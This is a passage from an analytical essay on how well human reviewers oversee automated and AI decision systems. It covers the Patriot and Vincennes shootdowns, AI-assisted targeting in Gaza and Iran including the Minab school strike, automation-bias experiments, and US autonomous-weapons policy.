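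His second criticism is that the policies legitimise flawed tools. Legislators and the public accept an algorithm they would otherwise reject, because they believe a person will catch its errors. Agencies can then praise the algorithm or play it down as it suits them. Austria's employment service, for instance, praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but called it a "second opinion" when critics pointed out its limitations.

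In a more serious example, Detroit police arrested a Black man based on a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The three companies behind the system blamed the officers, as did the police chief, who said the investigation had failed even though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to put such a system into use.

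He concludes that if policymakers don't trust an algorithm without frequent overrides, they should improve it or stop using it. He proposes that agencies publicly justify each tool before adopting it, instead of relying on individual reviewers.

### How much of the critique survives

The best reply to Green is that he often compares the reviewer with the wrong alternative. He is probably right that people's overrides tend to make an accurate tool's decisions worse. But in courts and hospitals a person would have to decide anyway, and the practical choice is often between a doctor who has the software and one who doesn't. Suppose a doctor alone gets 80% of diagnoses right, the software gets 90%, and the doctor using the software gets 86%. Her overrides make her four points less accurate than the software alone, but her patients still get more correct diagnoses than they did before the hospital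 bought it. Green accepts that algorithmic advice can make human predictions more accurate.

The reply works only where the tool improves the person's decisions, and this varies. Green cites one study in which an algorithm's errors made experts' judgments worse. He also cites an evaluation of the child welfare tool used in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which found that staff overrode many of its errors. He considers it an open question how much human oversight could improve. His claim that people cannot oversee algorithms reliably is therefore too strong if it means that nobody ever does, but it is a reasonable starting assumption about an untested system.

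The reply is a weaker answer to the second charge. A legislature that approved the 90% tool because it expected doctors to raise the figure to 95% was misled, even though patients gained.

Green's survey dates from 2022, so it covers the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act but not the law adopted in 2024. That law is more specific than the policies he criticised for leaving "meaningful" undefined. It also sets rules on risk management, data and documentation, so it doesn't rely on the overseer alone to make a bad system safe.

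Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 requires anyone to show that overseers catch errors. A hospital could appoint a trained radiologist with full authority to reject the software's findings, give her a stop button and keep the logs for six months, without learning what share of the software's errors she corrects or how many correct findings she wrongly rejects. It could measure both by mixing scans with known answers into her ordinary work. A regulator might decide that people can "effectively" oversee a system only if it has passed such a test, and the delayed technical standards could include the same condition, but the wording of the two articles doesn't require it.

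## Air defence: the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and the USS Vincennes

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three aircrew. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, a cruiser with the Navy's most advanced air-defence system, had shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. People could have prevented each of these launches. The Patriot crews accepted a computer's mistake, while the official investigation into the Vincennes concluded that its crew had misread correct data.

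### From radar track to launch

An air-defence radar measures where an object is and how it is moving. The computer follows the object as a numbered *track* and compares its flight profile with stored criteria for different threats. It also uses *identification friend or foe* (IFF), in which the battery sends a radio signal and a friendly aircraft's transponder replies with a code. A friendly aircraft with a broken transponder will fail to reply, just as a hostile missile would.

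Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that Patriot's semi-automatic mode keeps the operator in the loop, while its automatic mode puts the operator on the loop. In either mode, the operator can abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley is a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years.

The logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works in lower and more crowded airspace, where the risk of misidentification is much greater. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use automatic mode. But in the 1991 Gulf War crews used it against Iraqi Scuds, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to manage each step of an interception. Hawley thinks the apparent success made the Army complacent, and it went on relying on automatic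 mode.

### One minute to identify a Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, an RAF Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew saw a symbol on their radar coming straight at them. It stood for an *anti-radiation missile*, which homes in on radar transmitters. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal and got no reply. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, they had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

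The Patriot computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles covered the many types available worldwide, and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

The crew had little information to check the classification against. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it into the battery's equipment. The battery's communications gear was still on its way from the United States, so the crew depended on a radio relay through another battery and could not see the wider airspace picture. The IFF check was also weaker evidence than it seemed, because the computer already treated a missing reply as one sign of a missile and the crew were largely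 repeating its test.

The Patriot crew could have waited, and the inquiry found that the computer would then probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army trained crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and did not focus on teaching them to identify false alarms. Waiting would also have been dangerous if the aircraft had really been a missile, because it would have been aimed at the crew's own radar. The crew complied with their rules of engagement.

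It is not entirely clear how active the crew were in the launch. The Ministry of Defence says the crew launched the missile, while Hawley traces both shootdowns to the Army's reliance on automatic mode. Either way, the crew failed to override the classification, and their power to reject it was of little use without a way to tell that it was wrong.

### A false missile and a misunderstood order

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted targets checked again before any further launch. They left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that the computer could select a target but not fire at it. Patriots shot down the F/A-18 under this arrangement, as Hawley describes.

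Electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director, who was supervising several batteries from battalion headquarters, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only for them to prepare to fire. But the batteries were in automatic mode, which he either did not know or did not remember, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker found no missile and homed in on the F/A-18.

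An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the interceptor, because it thought he had enough evidence to do so. Hawley considers the reprimand unwarranted and attributes the board's reasoning to hindsight bias. He doubts that the launch crew knew for certain that they had engaged an F/A-18. The episode partly fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone. The director's order set off the launch, but the Army had given him a safeguard that he could switch off without realising it.

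The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reports that in another incident an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy missile site. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* adds that a Patriot system had mistakenly tracked the fighter, which bombed a radar in response. The system's error had put the Patriot crew in danger too, although there was no launch for them to stop.

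### Why the crews' trust seemed reasonable

Patriot did its main job well. Nine Iraqi ballistic missiles threatened areas it was defending, and the Defense Science Board counts eight of the interceptions as successes and the ninth as a probable success. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so there was roughly one shootdown for every 20,000 sorties. A crew could reasonably have concluded that the system almost never misclassified a friendly aircraft as a missile.

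But crews review only the few tracks that the computer classifies as threats, and the error rate among those was far higher than among all flights. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units, two of them (18%) against friendly aircraft. With over 4,000 friendly sorties for every hostile missile, even a very low rate of misclassification produces enough false alarms to matter.

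With an error rate of 18%, the formula from the first section implies that a reviewer would have improved accuracy if she had been more than 4.5 times as likely to stop a mistaken launch as a correct one. But the two kinds of error have very different consequences. The coalition feared that the Iraqi missiles might carry chemical warheads, and wrongly stopping one interceptor could have killed far more people than were in the two aircraft.

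The 11 engagements also can't show how well the crews caught errors, because they include only launches that went ahead, not false tracks that an operator rejected. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls in 1991, but nobody can calculate a correction rate from those.

### Hawley on supervisory control

Hawley calls the operator's job in automatic mode *supervisory control*, which is another term for being on the loop. He thinks people are very bad at it, for reasons that go beyond the mistakes of particular crews.

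One problem is boredom. Major General Michael Vane, who asked Hawley's laboratory to study the shootdowns, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". When something does happen, operators first have to work out what is going on, and they are slower to notice a problem than if they had been controlling the system all along. They also get less practice at making the decisions the machine normally makes. Yet they need to intervene in the unusual cases, which demand the most skill and are the hardest to rehearse in a simulator.

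The Army's training made this worse. Its own board of inquiry criticised Patriot courses for teaching rote drills rather than critical thinking. Hawley argues that operators trained this way cope as badly as the software with situations that don't fit the pattern. He calls an automated system with a poorly trained crew "a de facto fully automated system", whatever its official mode.

This is a serious problem for any rule that requires only a human supervisor. Hawley writes that American air-defence systems have long had to operate under "positive human control", a requirement similar to the Pentagon's later policy on autonomous weapons, but that nobody ever clearly defined it. In his experience, the requirement had little effect, and officials would claim to have met it with little more than "a warm body" at the controls.

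He is not a neutral witness, because he had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992 and his account is partly about how it ignored him. But the Ministry of Defence and the Defense Science Board also found that the Army had trained crews to trust the system, which supports his central claim. He doesn't want people to approve every shot, because operators who distrust the automation and supervise it too closely could be overwhelmed in an attack by many ballistic missiles at once.

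### The airliner and the Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both military and civilian aircraft. A sailor checking the airliner's IFF (identification friend or foe) signal picked up a military code and announced that the plane was an F-14 fighter. The code probably came from another aircraft, because he had set his equipment to query the area around the airfield and the equipment did not follow the airliner automatically.

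The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) describes what followed. The aircraft headed straight for the ship and did not answer radio warnings. The captain, William Rogers, had less than five minutes to decide after learning of the possible threat. When the aircraft was between 15 and 12 miles away, one of his team reported that it was descending, as an attacking fighter might. But it was climbing, and the data from Aegis, the ship's combat system, were accurate. Within 20 to 30 seconds of the first report of a descent, Rogers decided to fire.

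The official finding was therefore human error, but the computer may have contributed to it. Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, explains that Aegis had matched the airliner with a track from another American ship, the USS Sides, and adopted that ship's number for it. Aegis then gave the airliner's old number to a US Navy jet that was descending towards its carrier. When Rogers asked about the airliner using its old number, his team told him it was descending, which was true of the jet. On this account, the measurements were right, but Rogers didn't know that the system had reassigned the number. *Machine Failing* (2024) also lists the Vincennes and the Patriot shootdowns among accidents to which flaws in software development and acquisition contributed.

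David Carlson, the captain of the Sides, correctly concluded that the aircraft was an airliner, although his ship had less advanced equipment. He too had heard that it was an F-14. But when he pointed his ship's missile radar at it, which would probably have made a fighter react, the aircraft did not respond. It also gave off none of an F-14's electronic signals, and his radar showed it gradually climbing. He didn't tell the Vincennes, because he assumed that Aegis gave Rogers better information than he had.

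The altitude report's role in the decision to fire is open to dispute. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued in his endorsement of the investigation that Rogers would probably have fired anyway, because an unidentified aircraft was closing on a ship already in combat. But Crowe had a reputation to protect, because, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported, he had first announced that the plane was diving. Cox notes that some other officers blamed Rogers's aggressiveness, and that Rogers had pursued the gunboats into Iranian waters against standing orders.

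Strictly speaking, Rogers did not override Aegis, because the system neither identified the type of aircraft nor recommended holding fire. People made those judgments and the final decision, so a rule requiring human approval would have changed nothing on the Vincennes.

### What the inquiries changed

Crowe wanted the ship's large display to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and crucial information to be kept separate from the rest. He also thought a senior member of the team should confirm any report that changed the team's understanding of the situation just as the captain was about to fire. The investigation recommended no disciplinary action.

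After the Tornado's loss, the head of RAF Strike Command asked for a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure and an IFF check with a control authority after each take-off. The Ministry of Defence reported in 2004 that work on the recommendations was under way. The Defense Science Board said the encrypted IFF had performed badly in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The board called for IFF repairs, safe return corridors for aircraft, better links between air-defence systems, and more operator control over Patriot.

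The most drastic change came immediately after the F/A-18 shootdown. Hawley reports that the Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific approval. Patriot shot down no more friendly aircraft in that campaign, but a ballistic missile often arrives before approval can be given. Iraq happened to fire no more ballistic missiles, so the restriction was never tested. It was still in place in 2017.

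The Army also added a feature called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator's explicit consent before Patriot engages a track. Like standby, it holds fire, but without the risk that an order to get ready will launch a missile. It doesn't give a crew more information or more time, so an operator asked for consent to fire on the Tornado would have been no better able to tell that it was a crewed aircraft. Instructors now use incidents like those of 2003 and teach trainees to question the computer's classifications. But according to Hawley, courses are not much longer, and the Army still moves people to other jobs before they are fully proficient. In tests of new Patriot software, crews still made the same sorts of mistakes, particularly when events departed from the script.

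## AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide, because what they took for a missile was heading towards them. Officers who choose people or buildings to bomb usually have longer. But armies now use AI to find targets much faster than analysts did, and an officer with hundreds of targets to approve may give each one less time than the Patriot crew had. Israel has used such software in Gaza, and the United States has used it in its 2026 war with Iran.

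### Nominating a target and attacking it

The Pentagon defines a weapon as autonomous if it can attack without further human action once switched on, a definition discussed in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. A *decision-support system* for targeting only searches satellite images and other intelligence and proposes a person or place to attack. An officer then approves or rejects the strike. The human is in the loop because no attack takes place if the officer does nothing.

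A judge has to sentence a burglar with or without a risk score, but an officer might never have considered bombing a particular house if the software hadn't nominated it. Analysts working by hand also pick wrong targets, and the software's error rate may be no higher than theirs. But at the same error rate, software that finds ten times as many targets also produces ten times as many wrong ones.

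CSIS, a Washington think tank, argues that the Pentagon still applies its definition of autonomous weapons mainly to drones and munitions, and that it should also cover software able to choose targets and direct weapons. On that view, targeting software enters that legal category once nobody has to approve its choices. While approval is still required, its value depends on what the officer does in the time available.

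### Twenty seconds per target

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation of a system called Lavender in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*. As Fortune (2024) summarised it, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 based on how many characteristics they shared with known militants. People with high scores became potential targets, as many as 37,000 at one point. Israeli intelligence reportedly knew the system was only 90% accurate. The data behind it included some civil-defence workers, which might have led it to score other rescue workers as militants.

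According to the investigation, the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists early in the war and did not require them to examine the underlying intelligence. In a passage reproduced by Longreads (2024), one source described the human role as a "rubber stamp" and said he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, only to check that it was a man.

Suppose these figures are right, and that 90% is the share of marked people who were militants. An officer who spends 20 seconds on each of 1,000 people finishes in just over five and a half hours. About 100 of the 1,000 are not militants, and checking their sex catches only the women among them. If half of the 100 were women and the officer rejected every one, he would still approve strikes on the 50 men, and if all 100 were men, he would approve strikes on all of them. At the same error rate, the full list of 37,000 would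 include 3,700 wrongly marked people, though not everyone on the list was necessarily attacked. These figures exclude relatives or neighbours whom a bomb might also kill.

At this error rate, the list contains nine militants for every person wrongly marked. If killing the wrong person is more than nine times as bad as leaving a militant alive, attacking everyone on the list does more harm than good. Using the list would then be defensible only if the review removed a good share of the errors.

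The army could have spent longer reviewing each person. Reviewing 37,000 people for ten minutes each would take about 6,200 hours, or roughly five working weeks for thirty officers. They would still have had to confirm a man's location shortly before the strike, but they could have checked earlier whether he was a militant, since that seldom changes from one hour to the next. If the 20-second figure is accurate, it reflects a decision about staffing and priorities, not the kind of time limit an air-defence crew faces when a missile is approaching.

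The figures are disputed. The investigation relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, and Fortune could not verify their claims. The Israeli army acknowledged that Lavender existed but called it a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It said its systems help human analysts rather than replace them, and called the published figures "baseless in fact", according to an article on The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion.

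Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, also think the early reports of seconds-long reviews were probably wrong. Citing a later *Washington Post* investigation, they write that the use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence that Israeli commanders were willing to accept. But if commanders set the required level too low, an officer could follow the rules carefully and still approve many people who were not militants. Responsibility would then lie mainly with whoever set that level.

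The article on The Cove argues that an army needs a clear procedure for reviewing such targets whether its officers take 20 seconds or 200, and whether the tool is wrong 10% of the time or 1%. That is true, but the numbers still matter a great deal. Before any review, the 1,000 approvals would include about 10 wrong people at a 1% error rate and about 100 at 10%. Outsiders can't tell which rate is closer to the truth without records the Israeli army has not published.

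### Maven and the pace of the Iran war

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to help analysts search drone footage. It has since become the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. The system combines more than 150 kinds of data and helps commanders choose targets and how to attack them. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which an American army corps using Maven needed about 20 people to match a targeting cell that had relied on more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. With a staff that much smaller, fewer people presumably look at each target.

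The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, and 13,000 by the end of the first month. It is unclear whether the larger figure covers American strikes alone. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) cites a CSIS estimate that the American campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks. The figures are at least consistent, since 12,000 targets over the remaining 29 days is about 410 a day.

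Officials told the *Los Angeles Times* that staff used to spend hours compiling lists of proposed targets, and that Maven reduced much of this work to several minutes (*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*, 2026). The strike rate, a thousand in a day or one every 86 seconds, doesn't show how long officers spent on each target, because they had drawn up the first day's list in advance and several people could work on it at once.

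When asked about its revised targeting doctrine in June 2026, the Pentagon said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets, NDTV reported. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, which ran the campaign, has also said that humans have the final say on what to attack and when. Anthropic, whose language model Claude formed part of Maven, fell out with the Pentagon after insisting that humans make the final decision to use force, according to NDTV.

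These statements establish who approves a strike, but not how long officers take, what they look at or how often they reject a proposed target. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war, according to Newsmax. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that armies use such systems mainly to generate as many potential targets as possible. An army with that aim has little reason to slow down for a more thorough review.

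### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children.

Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation of the Minab school strike told reporters that over-reliance on AI was one of several causes. But they spoke anonymously, and in mid-October 2026 the Pentagon said the inquiry was still under way and had not released a report. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* and The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* repeat the finding, but both attribute it to Bloomberg, so they do not independently confirm it. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes that the available reporting does not show that an AI system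 decided to attack the school.

The error began with an outdated American intelligence record that still listed the school as a military facility. The school stood on land that had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound, but by 2017 walls separated it from the base, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. The Los Angeles Times reports that an analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Planners then entered the site into Maven under its old classification, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day.

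The officials said some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, although it isn't clear why. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. If the officials are right, the staff made what Parasuraman and Manzey call an error of omission, taking the absence of a warning to mean that nothing was wrong.

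The mistake was also a missed override, because several people had the chance to prevent it. Analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders traditionally all help approve a target. But the Trump administration had demanded an overwhelming first attack, which left less time to check the target list. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by about 90%, leaving one of ten people at Central Command. Nobody from those teams reviewed the school. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory, and the officials could not say whether one would have caught the mistake.

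A recent satellite image might have been enough to check the target at Minab, whereas the Patriot crew had almost nothing to check their computer's classification against. It is hard to say how much difference AI made at Minab, because a rushed staff working from the same outdated record could have chosen the school without it. Planners have a duty to verify a target whatever software they use, and UN investigators concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify this one. They also found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime.

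Since the strike, Palantir has added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence on a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that it has already caught some. NDTV reports that several experts favour similar automatic checks against public sources such as Google Maps, with a person reviewing any anomaly. For catching outdated records, such checks seem more promising than telling officers to be careful, since software can check every target on a list of a thousand without the lapses that fatigue causes in people. But they also give officers a better reason than they had at Minab to assume that an unflagged target is safe to strike.

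### Friend or enemy: the aircraft experiments

Two experiments before the war tested how people respond to AI advice on a simple military task. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024), about 9,000 adults in nine countries tried to tell whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. Participants looked for three features, such as the shape of the tail, and practised on five images. They then classified ten more, with parts of the aircraft hidden and seven or ten seconds for each image.

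After most answers, participants received advice from what the researchers described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers said this adviser had either completed extensive testing and training or was still undergoing them, and they randomly varied whether the advice was correct. These three variations produced eight conditions, and in a ninth, participants got no advice. Those who got advice could keep their first answer or switch.

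They switched 23% of the time. With AI advice, the likelihood of switching depended on how much they knew about AI and had used it. The estimated probability was 20% for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25% for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know a little about AI are the most likely to rely on it too much.

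However, someone who changes a wrong answer after good advice has used the tool well, so switching is not in itself an error. The advice was apparently wrong about half the time, far more often than an army would tolerate in combat. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, when guessing would have given 2.5, so many of them had little basis for accepting or rejecting the advice.

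Horowitz and Kahn defended using lay people by arguing that there was no reason to expect military staff to do the task differently, but their later study with Samotin gives a reason to doubt this. They ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated participants from the original survey who were 25 or younger. The cadets got 77% of the practice images right, against 52% for the civilians.

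When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer in an estimated 8.3% of cases, compared with 18.2% for the civilians, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores and knowledge of AI. The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as well tested, whether it was an AI or a human. These results are encouraging for armies that rely on training, but they do not prove that training made the difference, because West Point selects its students and the civilians had taken the survey three years earlier, when fewer people had used AI tools.

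Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice about as often as civilians did, in 44.4% of the trials analysed compared with 45.1%. These figures are questionable. The researchers say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer. But 236 cadets did five easier rounds each, with AI advice in about four-ninths of them, which makes roughly 524 trials. The analysis covers 516, so it seems to have excluded almost none. Some cadets who kept a correct answer that the AI agreed with may therefore have been counted as rejecting its advice.

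The cadets were not yet officers, and Kahn and colleagues call for similar experiments with non-commissioned officers and mid- or late-career officers. The design also could not measure errors of omission, the kind that the officials described at Minab. Judging ten aircraft in a 12-minute survey also differs greatly from approving hundreds of strikes during a war.

### What strike records would have to show

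The Cove's article proposes that every strike recommended by AI should leave a record of the model, its confidence score, the evidence people used to verify the target and any doubts about the training data. This record would help investigators reconstruct a strike that went wrong, but it would not show how good the officers' overrides are, because it leaves out the nominations they rejected. An army would need to record more to measure *e*, *c* and *h* from the first section's formula.

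| Question | What the army would have to record |
|---|---|
| How often is the tool wrong (*e*)? | Every nomination, plus the findings of independent analysts who examine a random sample without time pressure |
| How many errors do reviewers correct (*c*)? | Which of the wrong nominations in the sample they rejected |
| How many right nominations do they reject (*h*)? | Which of the right nominations in the sample they rejected |
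| Did the reviewer examine the target? | Time spent, files opened, the date of the latest image and the reason for the decision |
| Would the reviewer have decided the same without the tool? | The reviewer's own judgment before seeing the tool's score |

The analysts should examine the sample before anyone acts on it, because after a strike much of the evidence may be under rubble, and the army that carried it out has a motive to count the dead as militants. If an officer rejects a nomination, perhaps nobody will look at that person or building again. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe the same selective labels problem for bail, but in targeting, the evidence about approved targets may also be destroyed.

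The sample also has to be large. An audit of 1,000 nominations would find about 100 errors if 10% were wrong, but only about 10 if 1% were wrong, too few to estimate *c* reliably. In exercises, armies could avoid this problem by adding schools, clinics and other known civilian sites to the nominations and counting how many of these sites the reviewers approve. They could publish the totals without revealing any real target.

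In October 2026, Congress was considering narrower measures. According to The Straits Times, a House bill would require the Pentagon to give a committee its final report on Minab within 30 days of completing it, and a Senate draft sought the release of that report and other investigations into civilian harm. These documents would reveal more about strikes that went wrong, but not how many bad target nominations officers stopped or how many good ones they rejected.

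## The attempt to write human control of weapons into rules

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), does not cover autonomous systems that aren't weapons. It applies to a self-guiding missile but apparently not to Maven, and it would not have set out how to check the school at Minab. Other rules, such as the Pentagon's targeting doctrine, determine what an officer must do before approving a target that Maven proposes. The Pentagon has said of the revised version that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions", but people could disagree about which decisions are critical.

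The United States has had a written policy on autonomous weapons since 2012, and countries have discussed international rules in Geneva for more than a decade. In 2026 the White House ordered a rewrite of the American policy, and the Geneva talks ended with an agreement to spend two more years on a text.

### What the American directive asks of people

The directive classifies weapons as autonomous or semi-autonomous by who picks the target. A weapon that chooses its own targets once activated is autonomous, even if an operator supervises it and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. A missile fired at a column the crew has spotted can therefore be semi-autonomous even if it steers itself at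 the end of its flight, while a drone sent to find and attack any tank of a certain model is autonomous.

The people who command and operate either kind of weapon must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This can't require someone to approve every attack, because the directive also explains how officials can authorise weapons that attack without further human action. A commander can exercise judgment earlier, when deciding whether, where and for how long to activate the weapon. Horowitz, whose Pentagon office handled the 2023 revision, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023).

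The directive requires an activated weapon to complete its attacks within a period and an area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must break off or ask an operator for more input. The directive also requires clear procedures for trained operators to switch the weapon's functions on and off. A short time limit makes it less likely that a soldier will surrender between the commander's decision and the weapon's attack, but the directive doesn't specify how short the limit should be.

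### Senior review and its exemptions

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second.

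The first review mainly covers design and plans. For example, the officials check that the weapon's way of choosing targets accounts for the risk to people and objects that are not targets. The second review requires results. Testers must have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do to confuse it, and lawyers must have completed a legal review. The officials must also verify that the controls, doctrine and training "have been demonstrated" to allow appropriate levels of human judgment.

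The directive accepts that weapons will make some errors. Minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and the directive notes that never attacking would always carry the lowest risk. That is a fair point, since an interceptor that never fires can't hit a friendly aircraft, but it can't stop a missile either. However, the directive doesn't specify what level of unintended attacks is acceptable.

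Some weapons don't need the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships or other crewed platforms against equipment such as missiles, when attacks are too urgent or too numerous to handle otherwise;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels against equipment;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

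Patriot's automatic mode seems to fit the second exemption, even though a battery in that mode shot down the F/A-18 in 2003. Exempt weapons must still be tested and allow appropriate levels of human judgment, but they skip the two reviews of the evidence by senior officials who don't run the programme.

The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on how the military intends to use them. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, points out that some weapons are technically capable of full autonomy but count as semi-autonomous purely as a matter of policy. Commanders need approval to use these weapons autonomously, but it is that rule, rather than a technical limit, that keeps a person in charge of choosing targets.

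The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need. A provision reproduced by AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, would require the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver within 30 days and explain the reasons.

### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the new version every year. He also told it to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI and to make sure that the AI it adopts is reliable and controllable, two aims that could easily conflict.

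The memorandum defines *controllability* as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". A person on the loop could meet that definition without approving anything in advance. The memorandum also keeps commanders accountable for respecting civil liberties and privacy law. It does not mention "appropriate levels of human judgment", so the officials rewriting the directive could keep, define or drop that phrase.

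The Pentagon had already clashed with a supplier over who sets limits on the use of its AI. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance, and that the Pentagon took "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company in February and March.

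A week after Trump signed the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to object. Gallego (2026) argued that weaker safeguards could lead to more friendly fire and more civilian deaths, and doubted that anyone could analyse the risks properly in 90 days. He asked six questions, including how the new directive would prevent friendly fire caused by targeting software as well as by weapons, and whether the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group has staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm. Hegseth had already cut most of the Pentagon staff who did this work.

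Gallego worries that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded American weapon into killing civilians in an allied country, so that the country closes its bases or airspace to American forces. The error rate measured in testing could be far too low for such attacks, because the enemy would be looking for situations in which the weapon fails. An operator would have to catch errors that the enemy had designed to look convincing.

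The deadline for the new directive was 3 September 2026. Tan described it as still pending in July, and no source reports that the Pentagon has issued it since, though the Pentagon may have made the revision without publicising it.

Meanwhile, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command at the end of September to bring the military's scattered drone programmes together. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that officials want the command to begin operating by October 2027, and wrote that the defense secretary can delegate the authority the command needs if Congress doesn't pass legislation.

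### The Senate committee's clause

An internal policy gives the military's critics little security, because the department that wrote it can change it. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed putting the main requirement into law through the annual defence bill. Its draft would require the Pentagon to ensure that personnel exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", and that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force".

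The Arms Control Association notes that the first phrase has never had a clear definition, and that the committee tried to make it more specific. Under the draft, a system would have to:

- allow human operators to supervise it;
- give them a way to intervene or stop it;
- have fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control;
- send them adequate monitoring data;
- keep records of the data and logic it used to select targets;
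- comply with international law and the rules of engagement.

The committee's draft is stricter than the directive in one important respect, because it seems to require that supervision always be possible, whereas the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon includes weapons that nobody supervises. That requirement could be a problem for a drone that has to keep working after the enemy jams its radio link. The draft still doesn't require anyone to approve each attack, and the committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

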